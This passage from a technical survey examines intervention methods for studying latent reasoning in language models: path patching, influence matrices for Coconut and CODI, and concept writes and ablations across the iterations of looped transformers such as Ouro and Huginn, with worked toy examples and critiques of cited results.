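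*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced this procedure for attention heads in GPT-2. The procedure changes a sender, freezes the heads in between, saves the receiver's resulting value, and inserts it in a final run. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes. Testing some routes requires a step to have two values at once. For example, to test the route from step 2 through steps 4 and 6 to the answer, step 6 has to use the edited step 4 while the answer uses the original step 4. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues handle this by copying each shared part of the computation once for every place that uses it.

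### Thirty-two routes from the first step

A route from the first of six steps to the answer can pass through any subset of the five later steps, so there are 2⁵ = 32 routes. Sixteen routes start from step 2, and eight of them pass through step 4.

Testing single links takes less work. Six steps have 15 links between them and six to the answer, or 21 in total. But GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and each can carry part of every link, so there are 3,024 combinations of head and link, even without separating keys from values.

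Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all links at once. For each link, it multiplies the difference between the donor's value and the base value by the gradient of the output. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that ordinary patching takes three forward passes per component, while the underlying approximation takes two forward passes and one gradient computation for all components together. The estimate assumes that effects are proportional to the change, so it can be inaccurate for a large swap. Each score also combines a link with everything downstream of it, so it does not measure the effect of a single complete route.

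Researchers can also start from a hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list the routes they think are important, feed every other route from a different input, and measure how far the output moves:

proportion explained = 1 − (change with only the other routes replaced) / (change with all routes replaced)

They tried this on induction, a well-studied behavior in which a model that has seen "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". In a two-layer transformer, the standard explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of the attention heads involved, so a simple route can evidently be real and still leave most of the behavior unexplained. When they added routes suggested by the explanation's failures, the share explained rose to 73.5%. One head, for example, also favored words from earlier in the text that tend to recur.

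A high score shows that the listed routes are sufficient to explain the output, but other routes may also contribute. For example, if a model takes a majority vote among identical routes, any set containing a majority explains the output perfectly.

### The influence matrix

Li and colleagues studied how effects spread between steps with a different method. They zero step t, let the model continue to a later step s, stop the latent reasoning there and record the teacher-forced KL divergence, averaged over the answer's tokens and over all problems:

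W(t, s) = E_i [ (1/L_i) Σ_u KL(P_u ‖ Q_u) ]

Here L_i is the number of tokens in the answer to problem i, and P_u and Q_u are the original and edited distributions at token u. With six steps, the matrix has 15 entries.

For comparison, they fine-tuned models to write out their reasoning and split each written solution into at most six segments. They represented each segment by the last-layer vector at its final token.

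To summarize a matrix, Li and colleagues rescale its entries to sum to one and compute three scores. Locality is the share of influence between adjacent steps, span is the average number of steps that influence covers, and late-in is the share of influence that ends at step 5 or 6. A matrix with 15 equal entries would have a locality of 0.33, a span of 2.33 and a late-in score of 0.60.

On GSM8K, written reasoning had a locality of at least 0.6 with all three base models, and its graphs were close to a chain. Coconut and CODI had clearly lower locality, longer spans and more influence on late steps. Coconut's graphs often linked early steps directly to the last one, while CODI's varied more between base models. Li and colleagues conclude that influence in latent reasoning often bypasses intermediate steps.

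### What the published graphs leave out

The graphs show only part of each matrix. Li and colleagues drop every link weaker than a tenth of the strongest one, then keep only the strongest outgoing link from each step.

Each step can have at most one outgoing arrow, so the graph keeps at most five of the 15 links. If step 1 affects step 2 by 0.49 and step 6 by 0.50, the graph has an arrow from 1 to 6 and none from 1 to 2. The graph therefore cannot show a step affecting the answer by two parallel routes. Many arrows can still arrive at one step, which makes late steps look like places where effects naturally converge.

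The summary scores come from the full matrices in the appendix, so the rules for drawing the graphs don't explain the lower locality of latent reasoning. Those rules do, however, exaggerate how cleanly the arrows skip steps.

### A chain can produce skip edges

The matrix records total influence up to a readout, so a large entry for steps 1 and 6 could come from an effect that passed through every step in between. For example, in one possible model, each step only copies the state of the step before it. The log-odds of the correct answer are s if the model stops after step s, and zeroing any earlier step makes them 0.

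| Readout after step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of any earlier step | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Each step in this model directly affects only the next one. Yet the strongest measured link from every step goes to step 6, because the late readouts are more sensitive to the same damage. The graph would therefore show steps 1 to 4 all linking directly to the end. Locality is 0.30 and the late-in score is 0.66. Path patching would hold the steps in between at their original values, which would reduce every skip effect to zero.

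An edge may also have little to do with the step it points to. When the model answers after step 6, the answer tokens can normally attend to all six latent positions, so an edit can reach the answer through an earlier position even if step 6 doesn't change.

Li and colleagues zero the output vector of step 1, which is used only as the input at position 2. Any effect on a later readout must therefore pass through the computation at position 2. A skip can bypass that position's output vector by traveling through its cached keys and values, but it cannot bypass the position itself.

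A weak link to an intermediate readout doesn't prove a bypass either. Suppose step 3 holds an 8 that the model only later multiplies by 2. Changing the 8 might barely affect an answer decoded after step 3, even though the model later uses the number to compute the final result.

### Whether the comparison with written reasoning is fair

Zeroing a vector removes different things from latent and written reasoning models. In latent reasoning, the zeroed vector is the step's entire output to the next position. A written step has many tokens, and the edited vector belongs to only one of them. The other tokens' keys and values remain in the cache, so later text can still draw on the step. Last-layer vectors in written reasoning also normally affect what follows only by selecting the next token.

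Solution length could also affect locality. Many GSM8K solutions have fewer than six written steps, and Li and colleagues treat the missing steps as absent. A three-step solution has two adjacent links and one skip, so its locality would be 0.67 even if all three links were equally strong. Short solutions alone could therefore push written reasoning past 0.6 if the averages count absent links as zero, but not if they include only the problems that contain both steps in a link.

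In these measurements, zeroing one latent vector disturbs distant readouts more, relative to nearby ones, than zeroing one vector of a written step does. This difference between the two kinds of model may well be real, but it doesn't show that written reasoning proceeds one step at a time while latent reasoning takes shortcuts.

### Tests of single links

A few experiments do cut or patch particular links. Liang and Pan's attention knockout is the clearest example. It sets the answer position's attention scores for chosen positions to minus infinity at every layer and head, so that the answer position cannot attend to them.

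The second thought was almost enough on its own, so in this small model step 2 can affect the answer without going through step 4. It is unclear whether it normally does so, because the first, third and fourth thoughts were each nearly enough on their own too.

The opening marker gives a clearer case of a mediated effect. In the swaps described earlier, replacing its state with the one from another problem usually produced that problem's answer. But when the marker was the only latent position available to the answer, Liang and Pan measured an accuracy of 4.9%, close to the 2% expected from guessing among fifty values. Together, these results imply that the marker influences the answer mostly through the thoughts that follow it.

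*Thought Anchors* (2025), which blocks attention between sentences of written reasoning, warns that this method forces the model to process out-of-distribution information. Liang and Pan blocked only the attention links into the answer, not those between thoughts.

In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) separate the two channels by patching the cache and the current hidden vector independently. In one of their problems, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. In the donor problem, 11 red balls remain, so patching that quantity into the first problem should change the answer to 11 + 8 = 19.

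In a CODI model built on GPT-2, the change passed through the cached values. Copying the donor's values from layers 8 and 9, counted from zero, made the predicted answer the most probable of a fixed set of candidates in 88% to 91% of cases. Copying them from layers 10 and 11 did so in only 2% to 3%, and copying keys alone or the current hidden vector alone was also much less effective. Copying values from only the last latent position succeeded in 20% of cases, while copying them from the last three succeeded in 98%, so the answer apparently depends on several positions at once.

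These results weaken a conclusion in *MUX* (2026), which reports that attention in CODI is diffuse and largely bypasses the latent tokens. *MUX* measured attention weights only in the last layer, and in the model that Ding and colleagues tested, the last two layers carried almost none of the effect. The two papers may have used different CODI models, but either way, a small attention weight in one layer is poor evidence that information does not pass through the latent tokens.

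The two channels can also depend on each other. In a pilot experiment with a model that stopped after three to five steps, copying only the latent part of the cache succeeded on 27 of 48 problems, copying only the hidden vector succeeded on 14, and copying both succeeded on 47.

These results don't carry over reliably to other models. Three new CODI models, trained in the same style and accurate on the task, had success rates of only 5% to 14% with the values from layers 8 and 9. In several models with eight billion parameters, the prompt's part of the cache carried the predicted answer essentially every time, and the latent part never did. Ding and colleagues therefore claim their mechanism for only one trained model. An influence graph from a single trained model may likewise not hold for others.

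Training may also determine whether latent reasoning forms a chain. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that trains continuous thoughts from answers alone, and identifies a mechanism by which training concentrates attention on the most recent thought. In the pause-token model of Aswal and colleagues, by contrast, thought positions receive no feedback and can pass information to one another only through attention.

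### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have applied path patching to the links between latent steps. Ding and colleagues come closest. However, the late values they copy already include whatever earlier steps contributed, so their test shows where the information is stored but not how it got there.

A small change to the influence matrix would supply much of the missing information by measuring the direct link from each step t to each later step s. For each pair, researchers would replace step t, including its cached keys and values, hold every step between t and s at its original value, and recompute step s. They would then let the answer tokens attend to the recomputed step s, with all other steps restored. With six steps, this would take 15 edited runs per problem.

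Most of step 1's influence on step 6 should remain if Coconut's link between them is a real bypass, and disappear if the model works as a chain. Leaving out the cached keys and values would invalidate the test, because holding position 2 fixed would then block every effect of step 1 by construction.

Researchers could apply the same test to Li and colleagues' chain-like account of written reasoning by editing the internal states at every token of a segment while keeping the text fixed. They could also test the chain as a hypothesis, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, by keeping only the links between adjacent steps and from the last step to the answer, and feeding the other links values from a donor problem. These mixed states may be off-distribution, so the experiment would need a control that keeps the same number of randomly chosen links. Repeating the experiment on a pause-token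 model would show whether the routes depend on the feedback loop, and repeating it on several training runs would show whether they are specific to one run.

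## Intervening on the iterations of looped transformers

In a looped transformer, each latent step is a pass through the same layers, whereas in Coconut and CODI each step has its own position in the sequence. Changing a weight in the looped layers would affect every pass, so researchers have to edit the activations of the pass they want to test.

Standard interpretability software attaches a function to a layer and runs it whenever the layer runs. In a looped model, this happens several times per token, so an intervention meant for one iteration can easily affect the others. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an ordinary recorder silently keeps only the state from the last pass. They avoid these problems by numbering each run of each layer separately. Ouro-2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times, therefore has 192 virtual layers, and an edit applies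 only to the ones they choose. They also hold Huginn's random starting state fixed.

### Five ways to edit a loop

- Skipping an iteration passes the previous state on unchanged.
- Repeating an iteration runs the block one extra time.
- Reordering exchanges two iterations, or changes the order of the layers within one.
- Patching an iteration lets it run, then replaces some or all of its state with a state from another run.
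- Cutting the loop short sends an intermediate state straight to the output layers.

Skipping, repeating or swapping whole iterations reveals little about any one of them, because every iteration applies the same block. If a model applies the block 16 times, skipping the third iteration and skipping the ninth both leave 15 applications, so the two edits give the same answer. Repeating any iteration gives 17 applications, and swapping two iterations changes nothing. The exceptions are edits to only some token positions, and models that add a different learned vector to the state before each iteration.

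Cutting the loop short does distinguish early passes from late ones. Popescu and colleagues call this a forced exit because it overrides any stopping rule the model has learned. How to interpret the result depends on how the model was trained. Ouro was trained to make a prediction after every loop, and Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so an early exit resembles the conditions both were trained under. For a model trained to answer only after its final pass, an early exit has the same format problem as truncating continuous thoughts.

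Wang and Reid found that Ouro's top prediction after the third loop matched its final one for 92% of tokens in ordinary text. But most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so this is weak evidence of how many loops a hard problem needs.

### Reordering and repeating layers

Changing the order of layers within the loop is more informative than exchanging whole passes. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared four models that each apply 24 layers in total:

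- an ordinary transformer with 24 separate layers
- a depth-grown model, which started training with fewer layers and gained more by copying those in the middle, with the copies free to change afterwards
- a fully looped model, which runs four layers six times
- a partly looped model, which runs four separate layers, then four shared layers four times, then four more separate layers

Kapl and colleagues found that swapping a single layer in the middle of the network impaired the performance of the fully looped model much more than that of the others. This happened both when the models had to predict the last word of a passage and when they had to work out a variable's value after a series of assignments. The partly looped model was about as robust as the ordinary and depth-grown ones.

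Kapl and colleagues conclude that the fully looped model is more sensitive to the order of its computation. The result could also arise because its four layers do everything, including reading the prompt and producing the output, whereas a swap in the middle of the partly looped model leaves its separate first and last layers intact. The size of the edit also depends on how researchers make the swap. Exchanging two sets of shared weights changes the order in all six passes, which is a much larger edit than a swap confined to one pass. In either case, the experiment shows that order matters within the loop, but not which iteration matters.

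In a second intervention, Kapl and colleagues removed one layer's output from the input of each later layer separately and measured how much the later layer's contribution changed. In the depth-grown and partly looped models, every fourth layer depended directly on most of the earlier ones, a spacing that matches the size of the repeated block. But the intervention measures direct effects on internal states, and a large effect there doesn't necessarily change the answer.

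Repeating a block of four middle layers in the depth-grown models, which had never been trained to loop, raised accuracy on one word-copying task to as much as twice its original level. The first extra repetition brought the largest gain. Accuracy usually peaked at two extra repetitions and often fell with more. The ordinary model rarely benefited. Repeating a block can show that a model is able to use more computation, but not what the original passes contributed.

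### Stages that recur in every loop

A looped model may be sensitive to layer order because each layer has a regular role within the pass. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for such roles by measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention across tokens. They also decoded next-token predictions from the states and trained simple classifiers on the states.

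The models went through a similar sequence of stages in every loop. In several of them, the stages in one loop resembled those across all the layers of an ordinary transformer. Ouro's attention, for example, followed much the same pattern within each loop as attention in the Llama models does from the first layer to the last. Huginn also repeated its stages, but they did not resemble those of any known ordinary model.

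Almost all of this evidence is observational, so it does not show that an answer depends on a particular stage in a particular loop. Blayney and colleagues changed the stages by ablating a component that produces unusually large activations, but they measured the effect on attention, not on answers. The repetition suggests why a model might recover from an edit to one layer in one loop, since the same layer usually does similar work in the next.

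Blayney and colleagues also ran the models for many more loops than they had used in training. The stages stayed constant in a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one, but drifted in Ouro. This fits earlier results, in which extra loops harmed Ouro's performance but left Huginn's unchanged or better.

To study the cause, they trained small models that differed only in ρ, the number that multiplies the state carried from one pass to the next. With ρ = 0.25, prediction quality remained stable beyond the 16 passes allowed in training, whereas with ρ = 1 it got worse. This controlled experiment tests how to build a looped model, but it compares separately trained models and does not intervene on any single pass.

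### Why early patches can look weak

A block that keeps the state stable can also shrink the effect of a patch. Suppose each pass multiplies the difference between the patched run and the base run by 0.7. After k more passes, 0.7^k of the difference remains, which is about 1.4% after 12 passes and 49% after 2. The same patch therefore changes the final state about 35 times as much with 2 passes left as with 12, regardless of what the two patched iterations compute.

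In the following toy model, the early iteration even does more of the work. Each pass moves a single number s towards the value e, which comes from the prompt:

s_i = 0.7 s_{i−1} + 0.3 e

If e = 10 and the state starts at 0, it reaches 9.97 after 16 passes. Suppose the model answers correctly if the final state is above 9, and researchers set the state to zero after either the fourth or the fourteenth pass.

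| | Pass 4 | Pass 14 |
|---|---|---|
| How far the pass normally moves the state | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Final state after zeroing | 9.86 | 5.10 |
| Answer after zeroing | Correct | Wrong |

The fourth pass moves the state about 35 times as far as the fourteenth, but only zeroing after the fourteenth changes the answer. After the early edit, the model has 12 more passes to recover. A weak early effect shows that the remaining passes were enough to reach the answer, but the model may still have used the early pass in the unedited run.

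Dividing each effect by the share that survives gives 7.6 for the fourth pass and 9.9 for the fourteenth. These are the values the researchers erased, and they include everything that earlier passes had built up, so the division doesn't solve the problem.

Real models don't have one constant factor. A patch may shrink in some directions and grow in others, and a large patch may behave differently from a small one. Blayney and colleagues measured how far each state was from the state after 128 passes. Huginn, the converted Llama model and the Parcae family settled quickly, while Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. Fading is therefore more likely to explain a weak early effect in Huginn than in Ouro. But these measurements come from runs without patches, so they don't show how fast a patch fades.

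Researchers can measure that rate by making a random edit of the same length after each pass and recording how much of the difference remains at the end. If almost nothing remains, a null result at that pass is uninformative. They can also renew the edit after every later pass to keep it from fading, but then they can't attribute the result to a single iteration.

### Rebuilding from the prompt

In the toy model, the term 0.7 s_{i−1} shrinks the edit and the term 0.3 e rebuilds the original value. Huginn has a similar second source for the original value, because it receives the prompt embedding e again at every pass. Wang and Reid tested how much Huginn relies on this repeated input by running the model for 16 passes and editing e from a chosen pass onwards, without directly editing the state.

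Wang and Reid first weakened the input e. At a quarter of its normal strength or less, the next token changed for all eight prompts, even when only the last four passes received the weakened input. At three quarters of its strength, seven or eight prompts kept their original next token. They also removed e completely from the eighth pass onward and decoded the state after each pass. Before the eighth pass, the answer had a median rank of 11 among all tokens. It fell to 2,749 at the eighth pass and soon afterwards to around 40,000, which is no better than chance.

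A weak or missing prompt embedding is an off-distribution input, so it might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to memory. A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing e with the embedding of another real prompt that differs by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the new embedding was present for only the last four passes. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one came close to the top rank within about four.

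Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its content from the prompt and has a memory of about two passes. If an answer stays readable through all 16 passes, the model may therefore be recomputing it rather than storing it.

The swaps used only three pairs of prompts, so the figure of two passes may not hold for every problem or every kind of information. Blayney and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Huginn's states improved for about the first ten passes, which would be hard to explain if the state kept nothing for longer than two. Some results probably last longer, at least as progress towards a stable state.

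### A lens for each part of the loop

Wang and Reid decoded these states with the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues had introduced for ordinary transformers earlier in 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of a later state when a coordinate of an earlier state changes slightly. The lens averages these slopes over 1,000 passages of text:

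J_v = E[∂h_target / ∂h_v]

Multiplying a state at virtual layer v by this matrix estimates what the state contributes at the target layer. The model's output matrix then turns the result into a score for each token.

The lens also supplies directions for interventions. If u is the output vector for a word, the direction for that word at layer v is d = J_vᵀu / ‖J_vᵀu‖. To ablate the word, researchers remove the state's component along d:

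h ← h − (h · d) d

To write a new concept, they shift the state's component along one word's direction to the direction for another.

The slopes differ between prompts, and over a long distance they mostly cancel out when averaged. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output therefore decoded little except punctuation from the first three loops. Wang and Reid made a separate lens for the end of each loop. For Huginn, they aimed lenses at passes 4, 8, 12 and 16, and each worked only for the one or two passes before its target.

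When Ouro processed the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", these lenses decoded words such as "boots" and "footwear" from its middle layers in the first loop. In the second loop, they decoded "Italy" from those layers, and it stayed readable in the third and fourth. This is an observation rather than an intervention, but it suggests that an edit to the country should start to matter at the second loop.

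Wang and Reid also found that the average slopes could not carry "Italy" from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third, although both states contained it. They argue that each loop destroys this content at its end and the next one rebuilds it. "Destroys" is too strong if it means that the information disappears, because the third loop receives only the second loop's output, which must therefore contain whatever the third uses to rebuild "Italy". A better description is that the information changes form in a way that an average linear map can't capture.

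### Writing a new concept into the loop

Wang and Reid's main writing experiment replaces a concept that the answer depends on. For example, if a question asks for the capital of France, replacing France with Japan should change the answer to Tokyo. Researchers can predict the new answer, as in an interchange intervention, but the new value comes from a word's direction instead of a donor run.

The experiment consisted of 192 trials on each model, with the states edited at every token position. The comparison model was Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 separate layers.

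| Model | Where they made the edit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Middle layers | 42% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Loop 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Loop 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Loop 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn | Last three lens windows | 13% |
| Huginn | Last window only | 13% |
| Huginn | Second-to-last window only | 3% |

A window is the series of passes leading up to one lens's target. In Huginn, writing in only the last window produced the same number of successes in every category as writing in all three. Writing in only the second-to-last window, with about four passes remaining, had almost no effect. That edit used a lens made for its own window, so the most likely explanation is that later passes replaced the new concept with one rebuilt from the prompt. However, Huginn answered only 44% of the questions correctly without an edit, which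 limited how large an effect the experiment could show.

In Ouro, single-loop edits failed for different reasons depending on the loop. In failed trials where Wang and Reid edited only the second loop, later loops undid the edit. The new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of the second loop to 44 at the end of the fourth, and the original answer returned to first place. When they edited only the fourth loop, the original answer was already in first place, and the failed edits were too weak to displace it, bringing the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

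An edit to the third loop succeeds 29% of the time, which is higher than the 21% and 25% for the two edits they compare it with. This contradicts their claim that its success rate falls between those two, as this explanation requires because the third loop faces some of both problems. The differences between the single loops are also small enough to be due to chance.

Wang and Reid conclude that a write into Ouro must cover every remaining loop. Their results by category only partly support this. The table gives the number of successes out of 48 for three of the four categories. No write succeeded in the fourth category, numbers.

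| Loops edited | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Editing all three loops instead of one helped mainly for months and animals. For countries, editing one loop worked almost as well. Wang and Reid point out that the directions for different countries are well separated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.67 for months. But the similarity for animals is 0.39, almost the same as for countries, so separation can't fully explain the difference.

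Editing three loops instead of one also increases the total size of the edit. Doubling the edit's strength in all three loops cut the success rate from 38% to 7%, so a larger edit isn't generally better. A fairer test would also vary the strength when editing a single loop, since the best strength for one loop may differ from the best for three.

Whether an edit succeeds also depends on what it inserts. When Wang and Reid replaced a concept that Huginn had already computed and was about to output, the new concept was among its top five predictions in 124 of 126 trials. They then inserted concepts unrelated to what Huginn was computing and asked it what it was thinking of. None of the 97 concepts reached Huginn's top 100 predictions, whereas in Ouro the inserted concept was the top prediction in 31% of cases. Wang and Reid link this difference to Ouro's training, which requires a prediction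 after every loop, but they tested only one model of each kind, so they can't separate the effect of training from that of other differences between the models.

### Removing a concept from the loop

Ablations gave a different pattern. Wang and Reid took questions that each model normally answered correctly and removed either the direction for one concept in the question or the ten directions that best reconstructed each state. The table shows the share of answers that stayed correct.

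| Where they removed it | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 100% | 14% |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 76% | 0% |
| Ouro, loops 2, 3 and 4 | 71% | 0% |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 100% | 96% |
| Huginn, last window only | 61% | 0% |
| Huginn, last three windows | 61% | 4% |

Removing one direction from Ouro's second loop changed no answers, which fits the idea that later loops restore it. Removing ten directions from the same loop changed most answers, so the later loops could not restore everything that was removed. Testing only the removal of one direction could have made the second loop look unimportant.

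The table contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that ablations in Ouro, like writes, must span every remaining loop. Removing one direction from the fourth loop alone did nearly as much damage as removing it from all three loops, a difference of two questions out of 42. The wider ablation was highly effective in either the second or the fourth loop alone. In Huginn, by contrast, both ablations fit the claim that an edit has to come near the end.

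The difference between the models also fits their designs, because only Huginn receives the prompt again at each pass. Ouro's later loops can use only the prompt information that remains in the state, although Wang and Reid describe them as recovering content from the raw context.

The narrow ablation seems specific, because removing an unrelated word's direction changed no answers in any model. For the wide ablation, removing ten random word directions from all the edited layers left 88% of Ouro's answers and 93% of Huginn's correct. This control removes the same number of directions but is probably a much smaller edit, because the wide ablation removes the ten directions that best reconstruct the state. A random edit of the same size would show how much of the collapse is due to size.

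The lens can also miss content, as Wang and Reid acknowledge, because it finds only directions that affect the model's next token. If an iteration stores something the model needs only later, the lens may assign it no direction, and ablating along the lens's directions could leave it in place. A null result therefore applies only to content the lens can find.

Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on a version of Ouro that had been trained further on reasoning problems. The model gave the answer predicted from the new concept in 35% of trials when they edited all three loops and in 17% when they edited only the second. When they ablated ten directions in the second loop, 11% of answers stayed correct. These results are close to the original ones, but both models come from the same initial training, so the two sets of results aren't independent evidence about looped transformers in general.

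### Matching iterations to the steps of an algorithm

An edit to an iteration is easier to interpret when researchers know what the iteration should compute. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to follow arrows around a cycle of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the arrows in random order, names a start node and asks which node the model reaches after a given number of hops, so the correct node after each hop is known. The prompt embedding enters only once, before the first pass.

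Sesodia and colleagues first trained linear classifiers to decode the nodes from the model's states. One model ran a four-layer block eight times. On eight-hop problems, it advanced roughly one hop per pass, although the first hop took about two passes and a later pass covered two hops. A model with only four passes made several hops in each. In an ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers, the nodes became decodable only near the end, in quick succession.

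These observations don't show whether the model uses its states. To test this, Sesodia and colleagues patched the eight-pass model on six-hop problems, using a donor prompt with the same arrows but a different start node. They copied the donor's states at two positions, the one that predicts the answer's first digit and the position of that digit, then ran the remaining passes. When they patched only the first of these positions, the first digit changed, but the second digit of a two-digit answer became the donor's in less than a tenth of cases. Patching a single position can therefore leave part of the original answer intact.

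Patching both positions after the second pass or later changed every answer to the donor's in two of five training runs. In a third run, the patch changed 97% of answers to the donor's after the second pass and nearly 100% after later passes. A fourth run reached 100% only when the patch came after the sixth pass. In the fifth run, which had not fully learned the task, between 46% and 70% of answers became the donor's. An early edit can thus keep its full effect through several passes. The prompt still named the original start node, but in most runs the model did not use it to undo the patch.

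This experiment can't show that the patched state held the current node, because the model would also give the donor's answer if the state held the donor's start node or finished answer. Sesodia and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which the donor had the same start node as the patched run but different arrows.

Suppose both prompts start at node 3 and ask for four hops. The base cycle contains 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9 and, elsewhere, 5 → 14 → 1. The donor cycle contains 3 → 8 → 5 → 10 → 7. Without intervention, the answer is 9 for the base prompt and 7 for the donor prompt. If the state after two hops holds only the current node, copying the donor's state, which holds node 5, into the base run at that point should make the model take two more hops along the base cycle and answer 1.

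The model rarely gave the answer that combines the two walks. In one training run, it did so 19% of the time when the patch came after the fifth pass, compared with about 6% by chance. The other four runs never rose above chance, and neither did any run of a model with 16 passes.

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the model uses the sequence of intermediate nodes to reach its answer. The patches support the weaker claim that the patched states determine which walk the model completes. The stricter test may have failed because the states also contained part of the donor's cycle, or because the model had already prepared some of the later hops. Combining a donor state with different arrows in the prompt might also have disrupted the model. Counting how often the model gave the base answer, the donor's answer or some other node would help separate these explanations.

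It is also unclear whether larger looped models assign steps to iterations in this way. According to Sesodia and colleagues, earlier work that decoded Huginn's states found little evidence of a chain of steps across its iterations. They suggest that the decoding method may have missed such a chain, or that Huginn's training discouraged it. Huginn was trained with a varying number of iterations, while each of the small models always had the same number and could learn to spread the hops across them.

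## What single-step tests miss when reasoning is redundant or distributed

Most of the interventions so far change one latent step and let the rest of the model run. When the answer stays the same, it is tempting to conclude that the step did nothing. But there are at least four explanations:

- The step is unused, so the answer doesn't depend on its state.
- The model has a copy of the step's content somewhere else, such as in a later step, the cache or the prompt.
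- Another route takes over. It contributes little in a normal run and more when the step is missing.
- The result is spread over several steps, and the remaining ones are enough to produce the same answer.

Suppose a latent step holds the number 12, which the model needs for its answer. Zeroing that step leaves the answer unchanged if a later step also holds a 12, whether it always does or does so only when the first 12 is missing. Researchers can distinguish these cases by zeroing the first step while holding the later one at its original value. The answer then stays the same if the later step always holds a 12, but changes if it doesn't, because its original value contains no 12. This test works for continuous thoughts but not for whole iterations of a looped model, where holding the next state fixed always gives an effect of zero.

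In an example of the fourth explanation, six steps each add one point to the correct answer's score, and the model gives that answer if the score is above 3.5. Removing any three steps changes the answer, but removing one or two does not, so the flip rate is zero for every single step and every pair. Each removal still lowers the probability of the correct answer, so log-probability can distinguish these steps from unused ones.

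| Explanation | Remove the step, recompute later steps | Remove the step, hold later steps fixed | Remove the step and the others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No change | No change | No further change |
| Copy in a later step | No change | No change | Answer changes |
| A later step takes over | No change | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Spread over several steps | Same answer, less probable | Same answer, less probable | Answer changes |

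A model can also need a step for one piece of information and not use it for another. In the CODI model that Liang and Pan trained, the early thoughts carried an intermediate value, but the last input reached the answer without passing through them.

### Two steps in numbers

The smallest case has two steps, A and B. Let the effect E of a removal be 1 if the model loses the correct answer and 0 if it keeps it. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

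I = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

| How the steps combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley value of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

(The half effects in the last row need a graded measure, such as the loss in the answer's score.)

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint effect among the steps. Researchers remove the steps one at a time in every possible order and average the effect each removal adds. If either of two steps is enough, the first removal adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each step goes first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. If both steps are needed, the first removal adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each step again gets ½.

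Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish two copies from two indispensable parts. They are also the same whether researchers remove steps from a complete run or restore them to a run that has none. The averaging discards the difference between removal and restoration that distinguished AND from OR circuits earlier.

*StateLoop* (2026) uses Shapley values on a looped transformer with a persistent state that later iterations can read. The researchers masked the reads and divided the resulting increase in loss among them. With seven iterations, most of the increase was assigned to the last three reads. The shares could be the same whether these three reads supply duplicate information or the model needs all of them.

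One weakness of the interaction is that it depends on how researchers measure the effect. Suppose A and B each add two points to the correct answer's score, and the best rival has one point. Removing either step leaves the correct answer ahead by 2 to 1, and removing both puts it behind. Counting changed answers gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, as if the steps were copies. Counting points gives 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct because the steps contribute separately. An interaction in how often the answer changes is therefore weak evidence of copying unless it also appears in the scores.

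### Single and joint edits compared

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) provides a rare comparison of single and joint edits on latent states. The experiment used small looped transformers and examined inputs on which the answer was right after loop 32 and wrong after loop 33. After loop 32, the researchers reset the state at one or both of the last two positions to the model's own vector from loop 31, then ran loop 33. These are the results for one model:

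| Position reset | Wrong answers recovered, out of 224 | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 165 | 1 |
| 32 | 61 | 148 |
| Both | 224 | 0 |

Resetting a neighboring position, 30, recovered nothing, so the repair depended on these two positions and not on editing in general.

Applied to the recoveries, the interaction formula gives 224 − 165 − 61 = −2, which is almost zero, so the two positions seem to contribute separately on average. But the average can hide large interactions that cancel out across inputs. The totals would be the same if two inputs recovered under either single reset and all the others under exactly one, or if 61 inputs recovered under either single reset and 59 only when both positions were reset. Researchers should therefore calculate the interaction for each input before averaging.

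In the last column, resetting position 32 alone broke 148 answers that had been right, while resetting both positions broke none. The single reset combined a vector from loop 31 with others from loop 32, and that mismatch probably caused the errors. From single resets alone, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the model needed the newer vector at position 32. Both positions belong to the same iteration, so this is an interaction within one latent step, but edits to separate continuous thoughts could create the same kind of mismatch.

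### Self-repair in ordinary transformers

The third explanation, that another route takes over, comes from research on ordinary transformers. Interpretability researchers call it self-repair, meaning that later parts of the model change their output in a way that compensates for a removed part.

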